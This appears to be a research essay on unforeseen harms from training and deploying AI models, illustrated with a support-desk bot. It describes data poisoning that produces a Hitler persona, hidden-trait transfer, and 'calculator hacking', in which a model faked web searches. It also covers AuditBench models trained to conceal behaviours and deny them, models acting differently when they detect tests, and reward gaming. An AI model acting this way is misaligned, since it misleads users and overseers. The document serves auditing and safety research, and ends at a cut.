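In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Evans says the team wanted to know whether a model could become misaligned if its training data contained no bad behaviour at all. They wrote 90 questions and answers about one person's life and tastes, such as a favourite soup and composer, and deliberately left out anything political. Each answer was harmless and fitted many people, but together they fitted only Adolf Hitler. After fine-tuning on these answers, the model gave its name as Adolf Hitler, named Hitler's mother as its own, and expressed Hitler's views when asked about politics.

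Checking each answer separately doesn't help, because facts that identify nobody individually can identify someone in combination. A fact that is true of one person in ten identifies nobody. Ten such facts, if they are independent, are all true of only one person in ten billion, and fewer than ten billion people are alive. The model had read enough about Hitler in its original training to connect the answers to him.

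Evans concedes that a human reviewer might have guessed who the facts described. A more obscure person would be harder to spot, and the team got a similar effect with early US presidents. But the researchers chose these facts deliberately, and a company is unlikely to assemble such a set by accident. The experiment provides good evidence that a filter for harmful examples can miss harmful data, but little evidence of how often that happens in practice.

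In another of the team's experiments, a reader would have noticed nothing even after examining all the data. The team taught a model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any numbers associated with owls and trained a second model on the rest, but it came to prefer owls too. The effect was strongest when both models came from the same original model. Companies often train a cheaper model on the output of a better one, so an unwanted trait could spread in the same way.

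Side effects can also depend on a combination of topics. Researchers trained a model on recipes that were normal unless they contained fish or seafood, in which case they included something poisonous. When asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when the question specified the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. A test would have to mention the sea to find this, and testers would have no reason to mention it.

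Nobody can test every combination of changes. Ten changes to a bot form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. Most will be harmless, but a team that tests each change alone can't tell which are harmful. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, for instance, combined several changes that had each looked beneficial.

Counter-metrics can also fail together. The nuclear plant at Browns Ferry in Alabama had five emergency cooling systems, and a single fire damaged all of them because their cables ran close together. Several of the support desk's counter-metrics come from the same ticket log, so one error in how the bot labels tickets could hide several harms.

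### New uses after release

Even a list that is complete at launch can go out of date because people change their behaviour. Slovic and colleagues give the example of dams and levees, which make floods rarer. People feel safe and build on the flood plain, so each flood does more damage, and the average yearly loss ends up larger than it was before the levees.

Customers of the accounting company might find that the bot is good at sales tax and start asking whether to take out a loan or sue a supplier. The test questions come from last year's messages, so hardly any cover loans or lawsuits. The bot's accuracy on the test stays the same while the advice customers receive gets worse.

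The details that users mention can also change a model's answers. Evans's team asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, how likely it was that the AI investment bubble would burst. Claude gave lower estimates when users said they were thinking of investing in Anthropic, but not when they mentioned Google or OpenAI. A developer could easily test for this now, but before the experiment it would have been an odd item on a list of counter-metrics for a forecasting tool.

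### Reasons for not looking

The argument so far has been about what people can't foresee. The sociologist Robert Merton took a broader view in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), an early attempt to explain why deliberate actions have unexpected results. He named five causes, all of which could affect the support desk.

*Ignorance* is the most familiar reason. The managers didn't know that agents passed on news of software faults. Merton added that acting on incomplete knowledge is often reasonable, because finding out more takes time that people need for other things.

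*Error* includes the habit of assuming that what worked before will work again. If the company's last three chatbots caused no trouble, the managers may reuse the old list for a bot they have trained much harder.

Merton used the phrase *imperious immediacy of interest* to mean wanting the intended result so much that one ignores other effects. A manager whose bonus depends on closed tickets may never ask what else will change. *Basic values* can also lead people to ignore effects. If the company believes on principle that customers should solve their own problems, it may not count a customer's frustration as a harm.

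The last cause is the *self-defeating prediction*, in which announcing a forecast changes what people do. If the managers announce that the bot will soon handle 70% of tickets, experienced agents may leave before the launch, leaving nobody to take the hard cases it hands off.

Better imagination would help with ignorance and perhaps with error, but it would do little about a manager who doesn't want to know. Merton did not measure how common each of these causes is, but his analysis raises the possibility that lists are short mainly because people choose to ignore some effects.

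### Foreseen by someone

OpenAI knew that sycophancy was a risk, and the accounting company knew that stolen accounts were, but neither made measuring the risk a priority. If most failures are like this, companies should spend less time on premortems and more on testing for risks that people have already named.

This objection is partly right, but the fact that someone foresaw a harm doesn't mean a company would have tested for it. Suppose people have publicly named 500 ways a support bot could cause harm, and five of them will happen. A company that can test for only twelve, and picks them at random, has only an 11% chance of covering even one of the five. Companies don't pick at random, so their chances depend on how well people can judge which of the named risks are likely.

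The discovery of emergent misalignment provides some evidence that lists can leave out effects that matter. According to the announcement quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues surveyed researchers who didn't know their results before publishing them. The researchers judged how surprising each result would be on a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and they found the real ones highly surprising. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), who confirmed the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, consider this a sign of an alarming gap in the field's understanding.

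The respondents only had to judge a result somebody else had written down, and it still seemed unlikely to them. If a colleague had proposed tracking it as a counter-metric when training a model to write code, a team that ranked harms by likelihood might well have crossed it off.

The survey is weak evidence, however. Evans calls it "a little survey" in his interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Researchers are also most likely to run surveys about surprising results, so it can't show how often experts are wrong. Other evidence that nobody foresaw the effect is indirect. Evans knows of no theory that predicted it, and Betley and colleagues write in their supplement that, to the best of their knowledge, no one had predicted it.

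### Hindsight

Some people disagreed as soon as the results came out. One wrote on Twitter that the researchers had deliberately trained a model to work against people's interests in one area, so it was fairly straightforward that it would do the same in others. Evans replied by citing the survey. *On Emergent Misalignment* goes further, saying that most people who claimed to have expected the result were misdescribing their earlier views.

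Such mistakes needn't be dishonest. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975), Fischhoff had people read about a little-known historical event and told some of them how it ended. Those who were told rated that ending as more likely than the other readers did, even when asked to answer as if they didn't know it. Anyone reviewing a failed launch will therefore tend to overestimate how many of its harms were foreseeable.

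A commenter on the post by Turner and colleagues argues that the effect is unremarkable because models generalise every concept they have learned, and "misaligned" is just one such concept. On this view, bad medical advice and bad relationship advice are closely related, so training on one affects the other. Insecure code is less closely related, and it produced a much weaker effect in the open models. Turner and colleagues replied that it is still a large step from advising someone to take the wrong vitamin to advising her to murder her husband.

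The commenter may be right about the mechanism, but the explanation came after the result, and it would have been more useful to a developer beforehand. The commenter did also make predictions that others can check, such as that models without any assistant training will start giving misaligned answers after fewer training steps.

Forecasting of this kind is getting somewhat better. *Training model to predict its own generalization* describes language models that learn to answer questions about how training on certain examples would affect them. They beat simpler methods on the less surprising cases, which now include emergent misalignment, but the researchers have not yet tested them on the really hard ones. Once researchers have seen an effect, they can add it to their lists and look for others like it, as Hunter and colleagues did when they predicted the side effects of fine-tuning one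 model from what had happened to others. The lists would still leave out the next effect of a new kind.

### Measures that don't need a name for the harm

The support desk already tracks cancellations within a year because they can reveal harms that nobody listed. Complaints and staff turnover can do the same, so a list with such measures can also protect against harms its makers did not have in mind.

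Broad measures dilute the harm, though. In the earlier example, the bot badly lets down 1% of customers, and half of those leave. If 10% of customers normally cancel within a year, the rate rises only to 10.5%. By the formula for A/B tests, an alarm test with 80% power needs about 46,000 customers per group to detect this rise, and the test takes a year. If the managers knew which customers to look at, they would see cancellations among them jump from 10% to 60%. They would then need fewer than ten such customers per group, or roughly 1,000 customers per group in total, which is nearly fifty times fewer. The formula is only approximate for samples of fewer than ten.

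Broad measures also miss harms to people they don't cover. Cancellations don't show that agents are exhausted or that a customer's employees got the wrong pay. Some harms even improve a broad measure. For example, a sycophantic chatbot could have excellent retention.

### How much of the argument survives

Broad measures catch some harms that a list's writers didn't think of, and many failures that look like surprises were already on somebody's list. The argument is therefore wrong in its strongest form, which holds that no list made in advance can protect against unforeseen harms.

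A weaker version of the claim is well supported. People who make a list can't tell from it how much they have left out, and they are likely to guess too low. The evidence that they guess too low is decades old and comes from studies about cars, but several research groups have found the same bias, and expertise reduced it without removing it. The claim about optimisation rests mainly on logic, and it matters most for a general-purpose model that a company has trained hard and lets millions of people use as they like.

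Nobody knows yet what share of serious failures were unknown unknowns. Finding out would require a record, written before each launch, of what people had considered. The accounting company could start one now. Its launch document already lists the risk that customers will stop learning the software, and the managers could add the harms they cut from the list, why they cut them, and an estimate of how many of next year's problems will be in neither group.

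## Searching for effects that nobody listed

The support desk's managers can list the harms they considered before the launch, but they would also like to know how many they missed. Statisticians can estimate that number from the pattern of harms that people found. The managers can then search for the missing harms with methods that don't require deciding beforehand what to look for.

### Estimating how many harms are missing

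The estimate from two overlapping lists in the previous section is an example of *capture-recapture*. In general, if one list has A harms, another has B, and C harms are on both, then

estimated total = A × B / C

If two reviewers of the bot list 12 and 10 harms, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 20 (12 × 10 ÷ 6). Together they have listed 16, so about four harms are missing from both lists. *Defect Management Strategies in Software Development* (2012) describes the same calculation for two people looking for faults in the same software.

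Short lists give rough estimates. With five harms in common, the estimated number missing from both lists would be seven, and with seven in common it would be two. The managers may also disagree about whether two entries describe the same harm. According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014), software inspections need at least four reviewers for a suitable estimate.

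A bigger problem is that some harms are much easier to think of than others. Suppose the bot can cause 10 obvious harms, which each reviewer has an 80% chance of naming, and 40 obscure ones, which each reviewer has a 10% chance of naming. Each reviewer will name about 12 harms, and about seven will be on both lists. The estimate will be about 21, when the true number is 50.

Some versions of the method are designed to correct for this. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018), which is about sending software to many outside testers, lists models in which bugs differ in how easy they are to find, testers differ in skill, or both. These models all work from what somebody found, so they cannot correct for a blind spot that all the reviewers share.

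### The chance that the next problem is new

Once the bot is running, the managers can use a log of problems instead of lists. They can estimate the chance that the next problem will be of a new kind by calculating the share of logged problems whose kind has appeared only once (the *Good–Turing estimate*). If 15 of 60 logged problems are the only ones of their kind, the estimate is 15/60, or 25%.

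To see why, we can take each of the 60 problems out of the log in turn and compare it with the other 59. Fifteen are unlike any of the others, so each of those would have counted as new. The next problem should also have about a one in four chance of being new, as long as customers keep using the bot in the same way.

With 60 problems this is only a rough guide. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate is wrong by no more than

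1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)

where N is the number of observations. For 60 problems and 95% confidence, this is 67 percentage points, so the guarantee is nearly worthless. For 6,000 it is under seven points. The formula covers the worst case, and the error will usually be smaller.

The estimate also depends on how finely the managers sort the problems. If they count a wrong French tax rate and a wrong Spanish one as different kinds, more kinds will appear only once, so the estimate will rise.

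Software testers have used the estimate for years. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme applies it to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program generated inputs to expose its faults. He treats the program's different behaviours like species that a biologist has yet to discover. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if no input has caused an error so far, the estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next one will. An error would itself be a new behaviour, so it can't be more likely than new behaviours in general.

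### When to stop testing

A team that recalculates the estimate after every test and stops as soon as it looks low enough will tend to stop after a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that lets a team check as often as it likes without this bias.

The method imagines a gambler who bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some level u. After each test session, the gambler's money is multiplied by

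1 + λ(u − Z)

where Z is 1 if the session showed a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet. With u = 5% and λ = 0.5, a session with nothing new multiplies the money by 1.025, and a new failure multiplies it by 0.525. As long as the true chance is 5% or more, the bet doesn't favour the gambler, who has at most a 5% chance of ever turning $1 into $20. The team can therefore stop testing when the gambler reaches $20. This takes 122 sessions if none shows a new failure, and each new failure sets the gambler back by about 26 sessions. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times, because early sessions often turn up new failures.

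Li and colleagues tested this on real sessions in which people used AI agents to write code. A language model described the failures, which the researchers grouped into 538 kinds. In 97% of simulations based on 4,961 of the sessions, the upper bound stayed above the true chance of a new failure throughout the simulation. It was also tighter than bounds based on Good–Turing.

It took 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. Even then, nearly one session in ten might still go wrong in a way no one had seen. An automatic labeller reduced the number of sessions that needed a reliable label to 896, but the total number of sessions rose to 8,943.

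The method counts all new failures equally, however much damage they do. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of sampling can bound the expected harm if an extremely unlikely failure could cause unlimited damage. Testing 3,000 support-desk conversations would reveal little about a failure that lets a thief into one account in 100,000.

### Comparing the old model with the new one

These estimates don't identify the missing harms. One way to find them is to give the old and new models the same prompts and ask how the answers differ, without saying which differences matter.

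*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) automates this search in three steps. The researchers first sort prompts into groups by topic. For each group, a language model then reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a description of how the two models differ. Finally, another language model uses the description to guess which model wrote each of several new answers. The researchers keep a description only if it improves these guesses, and they limit the expected share of false descriptions among those they keep to 5%.

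They tested three changes to open models: training on another model's written reasoning, directly editing ten facts in a model's weights, and fine-tuning a model to forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many descriptions passed on average, and its headings give the number proposed.

| Change | Personality and values (135) | Unfinished texts about named subjects (50) | Common misconceptions (15) |
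|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The edited model is the most useful example for anyone choosing counter-metrics. A standard yes-or-no personality test showed almost no change. But in free text the model kept drifting towards Albania, Belarus and the USSR, and described entertainers as political figures. One of the ten edits was about the capital of Albania. The model also became more willing to justify harm or deception, an unexpected effect of correcting a few facts.

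The zero for Harry Potter is reassuring about false alarms, because the method proposed 135 differences and rejected them all. On unfinished texts, it did find that the model gave vaguer and less accurate answers, but the effect was mild. Even with the best description, the judging model correctly ranked a pair of answers, one from each model, only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

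A description can pass without being true in every detail, since one accurate clause may be enough to tell the models apart. But the method is cheap, at about nine cents per proposed description, or $18 for all 200. The managers could also measure false alarms by giving the tool two sets of answers from the same bot, because any difference it reported would be false.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar search on two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, using 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The search found changes that Google had not documented. The newer version used tables in 13.9% of answers, up from 0.7%, and mathematical notation in 11.1%, up from 5.2%.

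Kempf and colleagues also tried the search on a model that other researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. The search missed this assumption. Few of the prompts gave the model any reason to reveal it. The search did find that the model's answers had become shorter and less accurate, both real side effects of the training. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have exposed the assumption. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models' internal features, but presents the method as a first step towards finding unknown unknowns, with rigorous checks to follow.

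### Replaying real conversations

The choice of prompts matters less if they come from the people who will use the system. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They then used an automated audit to look for new kinds of misbehaviour and graders to count the known kinds. The accounting company could do the same with last month's tickets.

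The researchers, who work at OpenAI, analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They know of one significant new form of misalignment in ChatGPT during that period. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers established only after the release that their audit would have found this "calculator hacking" beforehand. This is a limited test of the method because it involves only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

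Predicting how often a misbehaviour would occur was harder. Among behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming that each behaviour would stay as common as before. The worst error was for calculator hacking itself. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real service, and say they have since addressed those differences.

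Replays have the advantage of looking real. When asked to tell tests from ordinary use, GPT-5.2 labelled conventional evaluations as tests at least 98.9% of the time, but labelled only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of replays as tests. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test is therefore less likely to change its behaviour in a replay. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the company has started to use replays alongside its other pre-release checks.

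### Agents that look for hidden behaviour

Unlike a replay, an auditor can test a model in situations that have not already come up. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an AI agent does this. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russian interests or agreeing with users who are wrong, and then trained the models not to admit it. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

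With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58%. It used another model to write many text openings for the target model to continue outside the chat format. But on the models hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two points.

Some tools made the agent worse. One altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued these false leads. Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester, helped the agent detect models that defer to users (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) but made it worse at detecting models with a hidden concern for animals (37 of 64, down from 60). A company would do better to run the agent once with the transcripts and once without them than to run one version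 twice.

A run counted as a success even if the other nine guesses were wrong, so we can learn little about false alarms from these rates. The agent also knew that each model had something hidden in it. A company auditing its own bot doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and someone would have to investigate every guess.

Human auditors have done well in at least one blind test. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four succeeded. With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The same people can't repeat the test because they now know the answer.

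Experts can also use a model and report whatever they notice, as the testers did when they found GPT-4o slightly off. Testers who hunt for failures can find rarer ones, but *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that finding an input that triggers a failure does not show how often the failure occurs. If a tester gets the support bot to reveal another customer's invoice after 200 attempts, the managers should fix the fault, but they still don't know how many customers it would affect.

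### The goblins

Users and staff were the first to notice the best-documented recent case of an effect that nobody had listed. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1, though the habit may have begun earlier. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

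The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and both users and staff noticed. OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several personality styles ChatGPT offered. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, which is nearly 80 times the rate per response in other responses.

The instruction for the Nerdy personality, which asked the model to be playful, partly explained the goblins. But it couldn't explain why they became more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI examined the rewards used in training. It compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with those words higher.

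Within the Nerdy personality, this was a mild form of gaming, since creature words raised the reward whether or not they made an answer better. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but as a side effect, mentions of creatures rose during training by nearly the same proportion when the instruction was absent.

OpenAI describes a loop that could have made this worse. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model writes more answers with goblins. OpenAI then uses some of the model's answers as examples for later fine-tuning, which makes the word still more likely. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Further investigation added "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" to the list of suspicious words, while most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.

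OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. When staff tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, they noticed the goblins immediately. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

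The evidence that the reward favoured creature words is strong, because OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks. The account of how the habit spread is less certain, because it rests mainly on two rates rising together. OpenAI doesn't describe training a second model without the Nerdy reward to see whether mentions of goblins stayed rare.

OpenAI had no warning from a fall in an evaluation score or a jump in a training metric. The replay study by Williams and colleagues covers versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, but its only significant new finding in ChatGPT was calculator hacking. Mentioning a goblin is hardly misalignment, so there is no contradiction here. Still, the result suggests that auditors who look only for misconduct can miss an odd but harmless change, even when it is a sign that a reward has gone wrong.

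### Diffuse, rare and slow harms

*The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay on the case, argues that people noticed the effect only because it took the form of a single noun, which anyone can spot and a text search can count. It says most such effects will probably be harder to see, such as a change in how often a model uses its tools or how confident it sounds. It also suggests that rewards affect behaviour they were not meant to affect far more often than anyone notices.

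The essay has no data on how often this happens, but the idea is plausible. Hunter and colleagues found that training one trait usually shifted others. Automated comparisons can find some diffuse changes, such as the extra tables in Gemini's answers, but detecting small changes in rare behaviour takes a lot of text. Suppose the old model had used "goblin" in one reply out of 10,000. Someone who already suspected the word would need about 76,000 replies from each model to detect a 175% rise with 80% power. Checking 50,000 words and correcting for the extra false alarms would increase that to about 380,000 replies from each model. A comparison based on 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have missed the increase.

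Even large searches can miss rare harms. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. Replaying one million old conversations with a new model would have less than a 10% chance of including it. They suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting for this in the estimate, but that requires some idea of which conversations those are. It also can't help if the new model can do things that never came up in the old conversations.

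A staged release, in which a company gives a new model to a few users before everyone else, limits how many people a rare harm can affect, but also how many can report it. Suppose the bot harms one customer in 1,000 and a tenth of those customers complain. If the company sends the bot 1% of its 100,000 monthly tickets, it has about a 10% chance of receiving at least one complaint in the first month. At full release it would receive about ten a month. A first stage without complaints is therefore weak evidence of safety, and the managers should call some of the early customers rather than wait for complaints.

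Slow harms are also hard to find, because most of these searches examine what a model writes, usually one reply or conversation at a time, and a slow harm may come from thousands of acceptable replies. Customers who gradually stop learning the accounting software still get a good answer every time. Comparing every old and new reply wouldn't show why the engineers now hear about software faults late, because the agents used to mention these outside the chat. The managers might find out quickly by asking the engineers what had changed since the launch.

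## Limiting optimisation when the list is incomplete

Even a thorough search can miss harms that are diffuse, rare or slow. But such harms often grow with optimisation pressure, so the support desk's managers can reduce some of them without knowing what they are. They can optimise less, or restrict how the bot raises its target metric. Both methods give up some of the improvement the managers wanted, and each relies on an assumption about the unlisted harms.

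### Weaker incentives

Economists studied a similar problem in pay. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed an employee who has several tasks, when the employer can measure only some of them. A bonus for measured work can draw effort away from the rest. Leaving aside the employee's dislike of uncertain pay, the best bonus per unit of measured work is

bonus = v − k × w

Here v is what one more unit of measured work is worth to the employer, w is what a unit of unmeasured work is worth, and k is how much unmeasured work the employee drops for each extra unit of measured work.

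Suppose a closed ticket is worth $10 to the accounting company, and a human agent's report to the engineers about a software fault is worth $40. If agents make one fewer report for every ten extra tickets they close, the best bonus is $6 per ticket (10 − 0.1 × 40). If they make one fewer for every four, the best bonus is zero, and the company should pay a flat salary. This method relies on agents making some reports without being paid for them. The managers also have to guess the value of everything they don't measure, which is hardest for work that nobody has noticed.

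Weakening a bot's reward is a little different. If training maximises only the reward, halving it changes nothing, because the same behaviour still scores highest. It helps only if something pulls the other way, such as a penalty for moving away from the original model. When training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, the best possible result makes each reply's probability proportional to

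original probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose the original bot uses a trick in one reply out of 10,000, and replies with the trick earn a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. With β at 0.1, the fully trained bot uses the trick in 69% of its replies. Halving the trick's reward cuts this to 1.5%.

Heavy-tailed errors are troublesome because they can produce rewards extreme enough to overwhelm the penalty. The managers can therefore cap the reward as well. If all rewards lie between 0 and B, no reply can become more than e^(B/β) times as likely as before, however harmful it is.

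*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes a test of caps on a language model. The researchers used a reward model to steer the model's choice of words, and GPT-4 compared 300 steered answers with unsteered ones. With strong steering and no cap, the reward could rise while GPT-4 judged the answers less favourably. A tight enough cap prevented this even with stronger steering. The test covered written answers, not agents.

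The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out, however, that lower optimisation pressure does not fix an unreliable reward. If closing tickets harms customers from the start, a bot trained with less pressure to close them will still harm customers, though less.

### Stopping early

In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, true quality rose and then fell as training continued. A team that could measure true quality would stop at the peak. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule for when to stop if a team can't measure true quality but can say how far apart the target and the goal might be.

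The rule treats behaviour as a point in space, whose coordinates record how often the system takes each action in each situation. The target and the goal are directions in this space, and θ is the largest angle there could be between them. Training at first moves straight towards a higher target. When it reaches the limits of what is possible, it has to turn aside, and the target rises more slowly for the same amount of change. A step is sure to serve every goal within the angle θ only if the step itself is within 90° − θ of the target's direction. The team should therefore stop before the first step where

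gain in target / change in behaviour < sin θ × steepest possible rate of gain

If θ is 30°, training stops when a step would gain less than half the steepest rate. Unlisted outcomes count towards the angle. If the managers care about some unlisted outcome as much as about closed tickets, and the two are unrelated, the angle is 45° and training has to stop when a step would gain less than 71% of the steepest rate.

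Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in about 30,000 runs in small simulated environments, including gridworlds, where an agent moves around a grid of squares. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the runs. With it, the true reward never fell, but on average the agents lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. They lost this much because the rule stops optimisation to guard against the worst goal within the angle, even when continuing would serve most of the other goals.

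The guarantee also depends on the angle θ being large enough. If θ is too small, the result may be as bad as training without the rule. The people who judged incomplete fault trees underestimated what was missing, and managers who make the same mistake will set θ too small. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward, but experts can only judge the effects they notice.

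Developers of language models can limit optimisation more simply by choosing among fewer drafts. Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, a method for finding the best amount of selection, which reduced reward hacking in their experiments. But the method requires some measure of true quality, and any harm that measure omits won't affect the amount chosen.

### Quantilisers

A *quantiliser* chooses at random from the best fraction q of ordinary actions instead of taking the best action it can find. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The abstract of her paper, in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system whose goal is to win money on the stock market, whether or not this causes a crash.

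The support bot could write 1,000 drafts in the original model's usual style, rank them by reward and send one of the top ten at random. Here q is 1%. A quantiliser can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so

expected harm ≤ ordinary harm / q

If one ordinary reply in 10,000 reveals another customer's invoice, the quantiliser will reveal one in at most 1 in 100 replies, however highly the reward model rates such replies. This limit holds even if the managers never thought of leaked invoices.

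Sending the best of n drafts gives a similar guarantee, because it makes any reply at most n times as likely as it was under the original model. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), it also comes close to the highest reward possible for a given KL divergence from that model.

These guarantees can still allow many harmful replies when the bot handles a lot of tickets. At 100,000 tickets a month with one reply each, the ordinary bot would leak ten invoices, and the quantiliser might leak 1,000. The guarantee weakens quickly if the bot quantilises each step of a task separately. With q at 50% for each of ten steps, a harmful sequence can become 1,024 times (2¹⁰) as likely. To avoid this, an agent that carries out long tasks would need to rank whole plans.

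The ordinary actions must be fairly safe. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, takes them from human demonstrations. If the demonstrations do at most k harm on average in ways that the target ignores, a quantiliser's actions do at most k/q on average. The post *when to use quantilization* explains that this assumption may be reasonable because people writing a reward may forget some failures, but shouldn't leave out mistakes that they often make themselves. Quantilising gives the best guarantee when the target may overrate actions. If the target underrates them, Carey shows that either copying people or optimising fully has a better guarantee.

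Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to travel forward without falling, but its target rewarded leaning forward, and under full optimisation it leaned forward and fell over. Quantilisers that copied the highest-scoring demonstrations did better on the true goal than full optimisation in all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q at 1%, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two.

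No tests of a quantiliser on language-model agents seem to have been published in 2025 or 2026. According to a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, how to train one is an open problem. Ranking a thousand replies is easy, but an agent would have to carry out a thousand plans or predict their results to rank them.

### Impact penalties

Another approach is to penalise an agent for changing the world, whether or not anyone has named the change as a harm. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward as

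task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

where d measures how far the current state deviates from the baseline and β is the weight of the penalty. The weight should be high enough that a robot walks around a vase to save it, but low enough that it still breaks eggs to make an omelette.

Choosing a baseline is tricky. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. If the baseline is the agent's starting state, the agent is penalised for the irreversible change that occurs when the person eats the sushi, so the agent takes the dish off the belt.

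Using the state that would have resulted without the agent as the baseline fixes this but causes another problem. In a second gridworld, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

Krakovna and colleagues instead compare each action with doing nothing for that one step. They also project both outcomes forward, so the penalty includes delayed effects such as a vase breaking at the end of the belt.

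The measure of deviation matters too. In a third gridworld, a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push it to the right, or take a shorter path and push it into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. Neither push lets the agent get back to exactly where it started, so a measure that asks only whether it can return gives both the maximum penalty. *Relative reachability* instead averages the loss over all possible states s:

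d = average of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

R(x, s) is how easily the agent can get from x to s, on a scale from 0 to 1. If pushing the box right puts 10 of 100 states out of reach and pushing it into the corner puts 60 out of reach, the penalties are 0.1 and 0.6, so the agent has a reason to take the longer path.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a method that replaces reachable states with a set of other goals, which can be arbitrary. The method penalises any change in how well the agent could pursue those goals, including improvements. In the experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, both measures avoided all three kinds of bad behaviour when combined with the step-by-step baseline.

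Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) connect the unsolved problems of impact penalties to three choices: the baseline, the measure and the weight. All three are hard to make for a support-desk bot. If the baseline is leaving the customer without an answer, the penalty favours a bot that says as little as possible. Nobody can list every state of a company and its customers, so someone has to decide what the measure covers, and it might well leave out what the engineers know about software faults. The weight has to be high enough to affect the bot's behaviour but low enough that the bot still does something useful.

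### Impact penalties on language-model agents

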